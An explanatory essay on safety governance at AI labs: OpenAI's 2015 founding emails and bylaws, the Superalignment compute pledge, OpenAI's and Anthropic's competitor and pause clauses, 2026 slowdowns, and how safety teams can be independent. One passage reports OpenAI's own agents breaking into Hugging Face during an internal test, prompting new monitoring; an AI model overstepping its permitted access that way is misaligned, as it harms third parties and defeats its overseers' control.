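# Safety as a first-class requirement in AI labs, and whether safety teams can be independent of boards and executives

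## The 2015 proposal and the parts of a lab's governance

On 24 June 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk a plan for a new AI lab. Altman was then president of Y Combinator, a firm that funds and advises startups, and Musk ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. The lab opened that December as OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT. Altman has been its chief executive since 2019, apart from a few days in November 2023 after its board dismissed him.

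Altman wrote in the email that safety "should be a first-class requirement", and that whoever ran the lab "probably shouldn't be on the governance board". Both remarks bear on a problem that large AI labs still have, which is that they largely decide for themselves whether a new model is safe enough to release. The staff who look for dangers in the model work for executives who have commercial and scientific reasons to release it, and the board that supervises those executives gets most of its information from them. Whether safety can be a real requirement under this arrangement depends in large part on who appoints and pays the safety staff, the executives and the board, and who can overrule them.

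### The email of 24 June 2015

Altman's plan had five parts, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a running list of exhibits from a later lawsuit. The lab would try to build the first general AI (AGI), a system that can match people across most intellectual work, and use it for "individual empowerment". Altman called this the distributed version of the future and said it seemed the safest. The sentence about safety as a first-class requirement comes next and begins with "More generally". He seems to have started with the question of who would hold the technology, then moved to safety of every kind.

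He did not define the phrase. It most naturally means a condition that a project must meet to go ahead, as important as the project's main function, rather than a goal that managers can give up when time or money runs short.

Altman proposed a governance group of five: himself, Musk, Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates, eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook's co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and the five would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious. Altman did not explain how they would choose their successors, who could remove them, or what the lab would have to tell them. All five were known for their work in the technology business rather than for AI research, so they would have depended on the lab's staff to explain the issues they were deciding.

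The researchers' pay was to be "uncorrelated to what they build". They would get a competitive salary and shares in Y Combinator, which holds stakes in many startups. Those shares would rise or fall with the startups whether or not the lab released anything, so researchers would have no financial reason to rush out a questionable system. Altman thought this would remove "some of the conflict", which is a fair estimate, since ambition and rivalry with other labs would remain. OpenAI did not keep to this plan. Employees of the for-profit unit it founded in 2019 earned money through equity holdings, according to The Decoder's *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk*.

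Altman then wrote that at some point they would get someone "to run the team", and that this person probably should not be on the governance board. "The team" meant the whole lab, which was to start with seven to ten people in a spare Y Combinator building in Mountain View. Altman did not mention a safety team, and a lab of that size would hardly have had room for one. He was separating the governors, who would decide what the technology was for, from the manager who would get it built. He gave no reason, but a common argument is that a person who runs a project usually wants it to go ahead, and so is a poor judge of whether it should.

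Applying Altman's rule to safety teams is a later extension that changes the problem somewhat. The rule would have put some distance between the board and the head of the lab, who has, if anything, too much influence over the directors. The head of a safety team is more likely to have too little, because bad news may reach the directors only through the chief executive. Both cases raise the worry that people will judge their own work or control those who judge it.

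Musk replied that night, "Agree on all." The exchange shows what the two men thought sensible in the summer of 2015, but it was not a binding commitment, and Altman had hedged the part about the leader with "probably".

### From a "second key" to the bylaws

By October, Altman had suggested a more specific safeguard, a "Safety Board" that would start with him and Musk and perhaps add three more members over the next year. He called it the "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. A second key offers no protection if one person holds both. In the same exchange, Altman asked Musk for money, so the lab's main funder would also have held a veto over its releases. Musk answered that governance was "critical" and that he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction.

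By 20 November, the plan no longer included the Safety Board. In an email to Musk that day, which OpenAI (2024) later published, Altman wrote that the lab, provisionally named YC AI, would be a nonprofit registered in Delaware. Its board of directors would consist of Altman, Musk and the machine-learning researcher Ilya Sutskever. The three would then elect two outsiders by majority vote. Altman also planned a bylaw requiring the board's consent before the lab released any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity". The researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule.

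This was the safety requirement's most concrete form in 2015, because it named a decision and gave someone the power to refuse it. It also abandoned the June idea about who should sit on the board. Sutskever became OpenAI's chief scientist (Musk, 2024, *Complaint*), so one of the three people whose consent the lab needed would have led the research that required it. Altman later became chief executive. The three insiders would have chosen the two outsiders and kept a majority of the five seats.

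One advantage of the change is that a board with a leading researcher on it can understand what a new system does, while the five governors proposed in the June email would have had to rely on the lab's account. But the director who best understands a project is often the one with the most invested in it, and Altman's plan addressed this problem only through the two outside seats.

Musk replied that he wanted the lab to be independent of Y Combinator, and that paying people a nonprofit salary and Y Combinator stock "muddies the alignment of incentives". He suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it. He did not comment on the consent clause.

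OpenAI left the clause out of its first bylaws, which took effect on 4 January 2016 and are included in its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's attorney general. The eleven-page bylaws do not require the board's consent for a release, and neither they nor the certificate of incorporation set any rule about safety. The state's form asked for current bylaws, and OpenAI sent this version in August 2017, so the clause was still missing more than a year and a half after the lab opened. The filing does not include employment contracts, so it does not show whether the researchers' contracts mentioned such a rule.

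On paper, the board hardly needed the omitted clause, because the bylaws put all of the corporation's powers under its "ultimate direction" and a majority of directors could have forbidden any release. In practice, the clause would have changed who had to act. A consent rule requires staff to get the board's vote before a release, whereas under a general power the release goes ahead unless the directors hear about it and step in. OpenAI's directors had the right to inspect the corporation's books and records, but nobody was obliged to bring a dangerous model to them. The law governing the bylaws also protected directors who relied in good faith on what officers and employees told them.

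The founders already expected to hold some work back. In January 2016, the month the bylaws took effect, Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that it would make sense to be less open as the lab got closer to building AI, and Musk replied "Yup", according to The Verge. The bylaws left the decision about what to hold back, and when, to whoever was in charge at the time.

The same bylaws have a much stricter rule about money. In any year when OpenAI had to report to California and took in $2 million or more, it needed an audit committee to oversee its accounts. No member of staff could sit on that committee, and the bylaws expressly excluded the president, the chief executive, the treasurer and anyone with a material financial interest in a firm that did business with OpenAI. So the lab's lawyers knew how to write an independence rule in 2016, but they wrote one only for the accounts and not for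 dangerous technology.

The bylaws made the president the lab's chief executive, under the board's control, and also had the president chair every board meeting. The 2017 form lists Christopher Clark as president and director, and Musk and Altman as directors. It does not list Sutskever. Clark's title is weak evidence of who led the lab, since The Verge describes him as OpenAI's former chief operating officer and others ran the research. Still, the formal arrangement was the reverse of what Altman had proposed and Musk had accepted in June 2015. The bylaws also made the directors the corporation's only members, so only they could elect or remove directors.

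That same summer the founders began to negotiate over a for-profit company. They treated board seats and the job of chief executive as linked, and argued mainly about the makeup of the board. Sutskever offered Musk three seats, with one each for himself, Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder. Musk wanted the right to appoint four members, which would have given him a majority, and OpenAI says he also demanded to be chief executive. Musk wrote that his control would be temporary and that he planned a board of twelve or more. Brockman and Sutskever still told Musk that the structure offered him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". In the same message they asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. The talks failed, and Musk left the board in February 2018.

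### Who does what in a lab

A board of directors is a small group with final legal authority over an organisation. It appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. Most directors have other jobs, but executives are often directors too. Boards meet only occasionally, and OpenAI's first bylaws required at least one meeting a year.

The executives are the chief executive and the senior managers who run the lab day to day. They control the budget, hiring, computing power and release dates. They also largely decide what goes into the papers that directors read before a meeting.

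Some labs have a nonprofit parent, a charity that controls a company. An ordinary company's directors look after its shareholders, but a charity has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duty to its stated purpose. When OpenAI sought investors for its for-profit arm in 2018, it warned them in the term sheet that the nonprofit's board owed duties only to the nonprofit. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the parent has been the OpenAI Foundation and the company has been OpenAI Group. Under the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), which OpenAI signed to get the state's acceptance, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security matters. The Foundation can also halt a model's release through its Safety and Security Committee. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s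 Restructuring* (2025) counts this power among the most important gains from the deal, although the campaign opposed the restructuring as a whole. DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, has a commercial parent instead.

A safety team is a group of staff whose main job is to find, measure or reduce the harm that a lab's models could do. They test models for dangerous abilities, build safeguards and write up the risks. OpenAI had begun to build a safety team by the end of 2016, when it had 52 employees. Its tax return for that year lists the team among its accomplishments. Safety teams usually advise someone more senior, who makes the decisions.

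The reporting line is the chain of managers between an employee and the board. It settles who sets a person's goals and pay, and who hears first when that person finds a problem. In a lab with a nonprofit parent, the chain looks roughly like this:

```
Board of the nonprofit parent
      |   appoints and removes
Board of the company
      |   hires and dismisses
Chief executive
      |   manages, through senior staff
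Safety team
```

Information travels up the same chain that authority travels down. A warning from the safety team passes through any managers in between and then the chief executive before it reaches a director, and each of them can soften or withhold it. In the diagram as drawn, the chief executive is the only link between the people who know most about a model's dangers and the people with the authority to stop it. If the chief executive also has a seat on the board, as Altman did when he took the post, the same person both passes on warnings and receives them as a director. A lab can shorten the route by letting the safety team go directly to a board committee, and it can let directors hire their own advisers.

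### How the emails became public

These emails became public through a lawsuit. Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in a San Francisco court on 29 February 2024, alleging that they had broken a "Founding Agreement" to run a nonprofit and share its technology openly. As Musk described the agreement, safety was mainly a permitted reason for keeping something closed. The June email came out with the suit, although The Decoder's version lacked the names of Gates, Omidyar and Moskovitz. Musk then moved the case to federal court, where *First Amended Complaint* (Musk, 2024) put more of the correspondence on record that November. A month later, OpenAI published the exchange of 20 November 2015 to show that Musk had doubted the nonprofit structure from the start. Each side was choosing emails to suit its case, so it helps that both exchanges reappeared as trial exhibits in 2026, when the U.S. District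 Court's *Pretrial Order No 1* (2026) required the lawyers to post admitted exhibits every day.

The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. Ruwitch (2026) reported for NPR that Musk wanted up to $150 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and the break-up of the for-profit company. On 18 May 2026, after about two hours, a nine-person advisory jury found that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explained that the jury did not decide whether OpenAI's founders had broken their promises. Musk's lead lawyer told reporters "Appeal", though the legal team told the court that it had not yet decided.

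## What it means to make safety a requirement

Engineers use the word "requirement" more exactly than Altman did in 2015. They mean a condition that the builders write down in advance, that can be tested, and that holds up the project until the product meets it. Under American aviation rules, for example, the maker of a large airliner must show that a full cabin of people can get out within 90 seconds through half of the exits. If they take 100 seconds, the maker has to change the doors or take out seats, even though the miss is small and the aircraft may be behind schedule.

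A priority is weaker than a requirement because speed, revenue or new abilities can outweigh it. Even when a lab's executives sincerely put safety first, they may still release a model on Friday when its testers have asked for another week.

Three questions help show whether an AI lab treats safety as a requirement. The first is whether a failed check stops the work, since a check that only produces a report leaves the decision to people who may prefer to go on. The second is whether the lab has set aside resources for the checks and the research behind them. Testers without enough staff or computers will miss problems, and a poorly examined model will seem to pass. The third is whether the lab still follows the rule when a competitor pulls ahead, which is when it has the most to lose by obeying it.

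The consent bylaw that Altman planned in November 2015 would have met only part of this standard, because it included no measure of danger and set aside no resources for assessing it.

### Promises about competitors

In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI worried that the last stage of work on AGI could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

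OpenAI's Charter promised that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. This was unusual because a rival's success would bring the safety rule into force instead of weakening it. The promise was also loose, because OpenAI would judge for itself whether the rival was safety-conscious and how close it was, and the details were left to "case-by-case agreements". The Charter's example of a trigger was a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but forecasts of AGI vary so much that a lab could nearly always find one that put the odds lower. The Charter also gave OpenAI a reason to keep racing, saying that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence.

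OpenAI's promise to help a safety-focused lab that was winning the AI race is missing from the new principles it issued in April 2026, Euronews (2026) reported. Five months later Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, judged that Anthropic was winning. Anthropic was the obvious candidate for OpenAI's help because it presents itself as the safety-focused lab, though many people would dispute that description. OpenAI has also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement, according to Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. That change matters less, because the word alone did not set a standard that a model could be tested against.

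Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published rules for measuring dangerous capabilities and choosing safeguards, has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This clause works in the opposite direction from the Charter's. It has four conditions: OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, satisfy itself that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

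An exception that a lab publishes in advance is better than one it grants itself quietly under pressure, and the duty to announce it has some value. The clause also makes some sense for misuse. If anyone can already get help with a biological weapon from a rival's model, withholding the same help from OpenAI's customers prevents less harm than it did before. That reasoning doesn't apply to the danger that a model will escape its developer's control, because one company's uncontrolled system does nothing to make another's safer. A promise to stay more protective than the rival also sets a standard that can fall as the rival's falls. If several labs adopted such a clause, the least careful of them would strongly influence everyone's safeguards. OpenAI's staff and leaders would also decide whether the four conditions held.

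### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, links each level of model capability to the safeguards the company must have in place. Under the original version, Anthropic would pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, with no exception for a rival's lead. This was close to an engineering requirement because it set out in advance both the condition and the consequence of failing to meet it.

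In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitments to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, which could make the world less safe. It now separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Later that year it called on AI labs, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began to build their own successors, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*.

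Critics took up the change that November. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the MisAnthropic Statement, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and published it the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signers' main complaint concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. They wrote that Anthropic warns this could concentrate power and escape human control, "yet races to build it first". The complaint about pausing comes from the accompanying announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026). According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the Center charged there that Anthropic pitched self-improving AI to investors as an advantage while warning the public about it, weakened its scaling policy by dropping the pause commitments, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

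More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to the organisers' count reported in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. This mix suggests that distrust of Anthropic reaches well beyond people who worry about AI safety. But it is weak evidence that the signers want the pause commitments back, because Verdon's followers would be unlikely to ask any lab to stop.

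The Center has a good case on the narrower point. Anthropic could still pause after February, and it did delay a model in November. But pausing is now a priority rather than a requirement, because Anthropic's leaders decide each time whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

### The Superalignment pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise of resources for safety in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment, which is the work of making AI systems do what people intend. In the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI wrote that systems much smarter than people could arrive within the decade and could even cause human extinction, and that it did not yet have a way to steer them.

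The plan needed a great deal of compute, the processing power used to train and run models. The team would first build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human researcher, then run it on a vast scale to solve alignment for stronger systems. The team would also use AI to help people judge work too difficult for them to judge alone, search models automatically for bad behaviour, and train some models to misbehave on purpose to see whether its tests caught them. OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to this work over the next four years.

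*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never got anything close to that 20%, based on interviews with half a dozen people familiar with its work. The team drew on the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned this team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. The team published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

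Five of the sources told Kahn that the compute shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other directors to dismiss Altman and Altman soon returned. Sutskever left the board and never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough standing to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed since the team began. On either account, the team's compute depended on what Sutskever could persuade his colleagues to give, and OpenAI had not reserved it in a way that would outlast his influence.

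Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) quotes him as saying that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, "until we finally reached a breaking point". Ten months into the team's four years, OpenAI told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. It was the first of several such reorganisations.

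Kahn's anonymous sources said they feared for their jobs or their shares in OpenAI. The company did not answer his request for comment, and it is not publicly known how much compute the team received. But Leike, who was in a position to know, complained about compute under his own name. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied on X that they were grateful to him and that safety work had to rise "to match the stakes of each new model". They wanted more rigorous testing of models already in development and less theory about future ones. That is a defensible view of how to do safety research, but it doesn't explain what happened to the 20%.

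### What 20% of compute was worth

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the amount of compute would have depended on what the promise meant. According to one of Kahn's sources, OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20% each year for four years, 5% a year for four years, or perhaps 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the compute in the final year. In every case, the percentage applied to the compute OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023. AI labs have been adding compute very fast, so a fixed amount soon becomes a small share of the total.

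Suppose that OpenAI's compute in July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year. On the generous reading, the team gets 20 units every year, or 80 in all. On the stingy reading it gets 5 units a year, or 20 in all. If total compute multiplies by *g* each year and the team gets *p* units a year, the team's share in year *n* is

*p* / (100 × *g*^(*n*−1)).

The growth rates below are illustrations, not OpenAI's actual figures. If its compute tripled every year, OpenAI would have 100 units in the first year, 300 in the second, 900 in the third and 2,700 in the fourth, for a total of 4,000.

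| Growth in total compute | Total over four years | 20 units a year: share of total | 20 units a year: share in year four | 5 units a year: share of total | 5 units a year: share in year four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 20% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Doubles yearly | 1,500 | 5.3% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Triples yearly | 4,000 | 2% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

If OpenAI had promised 20% of each year's compute, the team would have received 800 units in the tripling case, ten times as much as under the generous reading and forty times as much as under the less generous one.

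A fixed amount of compute is still useful. Eighty units can run the same calculations whether the rest of the company has 100 or 2,700, and in July 2023 a fifth of OpenAI's compute was a very large allocation for this kind of research. "Secured" may also have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, in which case the fifth was taken from a larger total. But the team meant to study the most capable systems, and as those systems grow, each experiment on them needs more compute, so a fixed allocation is enough for fewer experiments.

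If the pledge is read as putting most of the compute in its final year, OpenAI had not yet broken it when it closed the team in May 2024, because most of the compute was not due until 2026 or 2027. The team could not have shown in the first year that the company had defaulted. OpenAI could also have counted work done elsewhere, because it had dedicated the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment and expected "many teams" to contribute. An enforceable pledge would have needed a yearly amount, a definition of what counted, and someone outside the research budget to check the total.

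Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI has required automated monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools during evaluations or reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company estimated that the monitoring added roughly 20% to the inference compute it covered (the compute used to run the models). The similarity to the 2023 figure is a coincidence, and the new figure covers monitoring, not long-term research. But this spending rises automatically as OpenAI runs its models more, and a manager cannot cut it without changing the rule.

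### Two slowdowns in 2026

OpenAI introduced that monitoring after its own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test in July 2026. It also halted work in its research clusters in which its leading models could run code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In mid-August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while researchers did smaller runs to gather evidence about the model's behaviour.

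So bad results can stop work at OpenAI, and the company says it lost a lot by stopping. But it had not set most of these conditions beforehand. Its earlier monitoring did not cover all the training and testing in which models used tools, and it wrote the tighter rules after the break-in. Engineers often write requirements after accidents too, and it matters more whether the new rule binds next time. One part of OpenAI's new rules looks promising. When the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A requirement should work this way, with work stopping when there is doubt, but OpenAI has not said what happens to someone who lets the activity continue.

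On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and it was moving more than 100 others, including some senior leaders from the teams that build its models (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

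This commitment involved a substantial number of people, but it is weaker evidence that a failed check would stop work, because no check had failed. Anthropic's leaders chose to wait and will wait longer if they are not satisfied with progress by January. They deserve credit for acting before an accident, but they were free not to, and the public has no threshold for judging when they should resume.

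The same announcement included something more like a rule. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that after training any model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. Anyone inside the company can easily check whether it has waited 14 days, and the rule will slow the company down whenever it applies. But the rule is still an experiment, and Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier. Amodei wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days across the industry for significantly more powerful models, so the wait in Anthropic's trial is at most about a quarter as long.

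### The case against a strict requirement

The usual objection to a strict requirement is that a careful lab that stops will hand the lead to a careless one. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. Anthropic's answer is a "race to the top", in which it pushes rivals to compete on safety by succeeding commercially while being careful. This works only if Anthropic stays near the front. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Two such delays would use up a three-month lead.

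One reply is that every lab can reason this way about itself. Amodei told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that Anthropic believed it had the industry's best record of preventing these risks. Other labs' leaders can believe the same of their own companies, and if they all act on that belief, none of them stops. A lead is useful for safety only if the leader eventually gives up some of it to be careful. Anthropic's delay suggests that it can do this. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, though a single morning's trading is weak evidence of the long-run effect. A lab that is already behind would find a delay harder.

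Karpf pointed out that Amodei was calling for a slower pace while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He was willing to suppose that the concern was genuine, but asked whether the industry should police itself at all. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026) considered the claim by leaders of AI companies that they cannot stop the race and can only run it more safely than their competitors. So8res was not sure whether that could justify building a technology that threatens everyone's life, but argued that anyone who takes on the job has an even greater duty to try to "change the circumstances". On this view, a lab that drops a pause commitment because its rivals won't pause should be working very hard for rules that would make them pause.

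Another objection is that no lab can make its models perfectly safe, and a requirement of zero risk would indeed be impossible to meet. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the popular picture of AI development as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers' choices change the odds. He accepted that the risk could never reach zero but thought that good choices could make it very small.

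Engineers rarely require zero risk. Aviation regulators expect a failure capable of destroying an airliner to be extremely improbable, commonly about one in a billion per flight hour, and manufacturers gather evidence that their designs meet that standard. AI labs have no comparable record of failures from which to calculate a rate. They can instead require particular kinds of evidence and refuse to go ahead without it. Someone must still judge whether the evidence is good enough, which is one reason it matters who that person is.

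Safety researchers also need powerful models to study. Superalignment's plan was to build a capable AI researcher and put it to work on alignment, and some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the strongest systems. Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, went further. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he argued that the best reason to keep training much smarter models quickly was defence, since people will need powerful AI to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents. He added that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

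Needing strong models does not determine how fast a lab should build the next one. Researchers can study a model that a lab has trained but not released, and a pause in training gives them more time to do so. In August 2026 OpenAI held back its largest run but continued smaller ones, and it gave safety and alignment work priority in its new secure systems. The argument that strong models are needed for defence is a weak objection to a delay of a few weeks to fix a known fault, but a stronger one to a long halt, particularly if other developers are close behind with models that attackers could use.

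### Altman at the Security Council

Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1% (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Taken literally, that would rule out any model with even a slight chance of causing a catastrophe, perhaps including some that OpenAI was already training. He also said that companies should not train a model unless they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control, which is a condition a lab could apply. It puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the aviation rules do, and it applies before training, not just before release. He did not say in the reported remarks who would judge the case.

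On competition, Altman came close to rejecting the idea behind the 2025 clause in OpenAI's framework. He told the Council that a race was no reason for rash decisions, and that OpenAI did not believe it was in a race that forced it to make them. "We have unilaterally slowed down in the past," he said, and he promised that OpenAI would do so again. The August pause supports his claim about the past. His promise is a chief executive's statement of intent, and it does not bind OpenAI as a published rule with a trigger would.

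Altman and Amodei both told the Council that a few companies should not settle these matters alone. OpenAI had written that month that technical work inside individual labs would not be enough and the industry needed shared standards on when development should slow or stop. A rule binding every developer would remove much of the fear of losing the lead. An aircraft maker can accept the 90-second rule partly because its competitors must pass the same test. But ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported that President Trump had told the UN the day before the meeting that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models within the previous week.

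## What makes a safety team independent

At most labs, the safety team would write much of the case for human control that Altman described to the Security Council. A careful reader would ask whether the team could have reached the opposite conclusion without losing its jobs, funding or audience.

A safety team is independent to the extent that the people whose work it checks cannot control it. Its independence depends on who appoints and removes its head, who sets its budget, who controls its access to information and to the board, who can overrule its findings, and who decides what it publishes.

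### Five powers over a safety team

The power to appoint and remove the team's head is the most obvious of the five. A head whom the chief executive can dismiss has to consider, before each unwelcome report, whether it is worth losing the job over. Control of bonuses and promotions has a similar effect on everyone else in the team.

Executives can also influence a safety team less visibly, through its budget. An executive who would never fire a researcher over a finding can still decline to fund the experiment that would have produced it. In an AI lab, the budget includes compute, which OpenAI's Superalignment team ran short of.

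An independent safety team needs access to the model, including early versions and training records. It also needs to be able to report to the directors without an executive rewriting its message.

A safety team is still independent if an executive accepts its finding and releases the model anyway, provided that the record shows what the team advised. It loses its independence if the executive has the finding changed. Similarly, financial auditors can be independent without running the company.

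If the team can also publish its conclusions, outsiders can see when executives went against them. Labs have good reasons to keep some details private, such as instructions for an attack, but someone outside the team can remove those details without changing the conclusions.

A team can easily hold some of these powers and lack others. Suppose that a lab's testing team has this arrangement:

| Power | Who holds it |
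|---|---|
| Appointing and removing the head | A committee of the board |
| Setting the budget | The vice president of research, every quarter |
| Access to the model | The team, without restriction |
| Access to the board | The chief executive, who sends the directors a summary |
| Overruling a finding | The chief executive, who may release the model anyway but may not edit the report |
| Publishing | The communications department |

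The team asks for three weeks of computing time to find out whether a new model can break into well-defended networks, and the vice president grants one. The testers finish a third of their experiments and write that they cannot rule the ability out. The chief executive writes in a summary for the directors that testing found no evidence of the ability, which is also true. The lab releases the model, and the communications department decides that the report is too technical to publish.

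The head of this team had a secure job and faced no threats, and nobody altered the report. If the head could send the report straight to the board committee, the directors would learn how little the team had tested, but they would still lack two weeks of results. To get those results, the team would need a budget that the vice president could not cut.

### The three lines model

Large companies, and banks in particular, often organise this kind of checking with the three lines model, which separates the people who take risks from those who oversee them and from auditors who report to the board. Its origins are obscure, but it became much more popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, worked out how an AI company could use it. Before a release, the work would go roughly like this:

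1. The researchers and product managers who build the model form the first line. They are responsible for its risks, so they look for dangers, add safeguards and report to the board on how well both went. Responsibility runs up from the research lead to an executive such as the chief technology officer.
2. Risk managers, lawyers and compliance staff form the second line. They lend the builders expertise and also challenge them, for example by asking whether the tests cover the right dangers. They still belong to management, usually under a chief risk officer.
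3. Internal auditors form the third line. They examine whether the builders' precautions and the risk managers' challenges were any good, and they report to the directors without going through the chief executive.
4. The board compares the reports. The chief risk officer describes how much risk the company is running, and the chief auditor advises the directors how far to trust that description.

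External auditors and regulators stand outside all three lines.

An AI lab's safety team can do work that falls under more than one line. Researchers who train a model to refuse dangerous requests are building the product, which is first-line work, while those who test a model that others built are closer to the second line. Neither group belongs to the third line while an executive manages it, however critical its members are. Schuett observed that technical safety and ethics teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management, and advised companies to leave second-line work to dedicated risk managers and lawyers.

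The model has well-known weaknesses. The builders may earn more by taking risks than by avoiding them, and the risk managers may be too close to the builders, or know too little, to challenge them. Risk managers may also not realize that they see only what the builders choose to show them. Because three groups share oversight, each may assume that another has dealt with a problem.

There is also little evidence that the model works. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, three quarters of those who knew the model said that their organisation followed it. But Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk to an acceptable level. The closest evidence concerned internal audit alone. At 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. These were the managers' own impressions, and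 those who had been through an audit may have wanted to believe that it helped.

### Internal audit for AI developers

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) focused on the third line alone. He argued that directors depend on executives for information, and that an internal audit team would give them their own source inside the company, with access that an outside firm would struggle to get.

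The auditors could sit in on meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether the lab was following its own safety rules, without having to repeat every test. They could ask how the testers decided which dangers to look for, and hire outside hackers to test the lab's defences. Schuett was especially concerned about promises to pause when safeguards fall short. A pause would be very expensive, so the people who judge the safeguards have a strong incentive to find them adequate. He also wanted auditors to be a contact for employees who feared retaliation for raising concerns with management.

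Schuett acknowledged drawbacks to auditing. OpenAI spent six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before its release, and he thought it plausible that auditors would have found flaws in the methods and added weeks or months to that work. Executives often find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent. Few people know both auditing and AI, so a lab would have to train auditors in AI or AI specialists in auditing.

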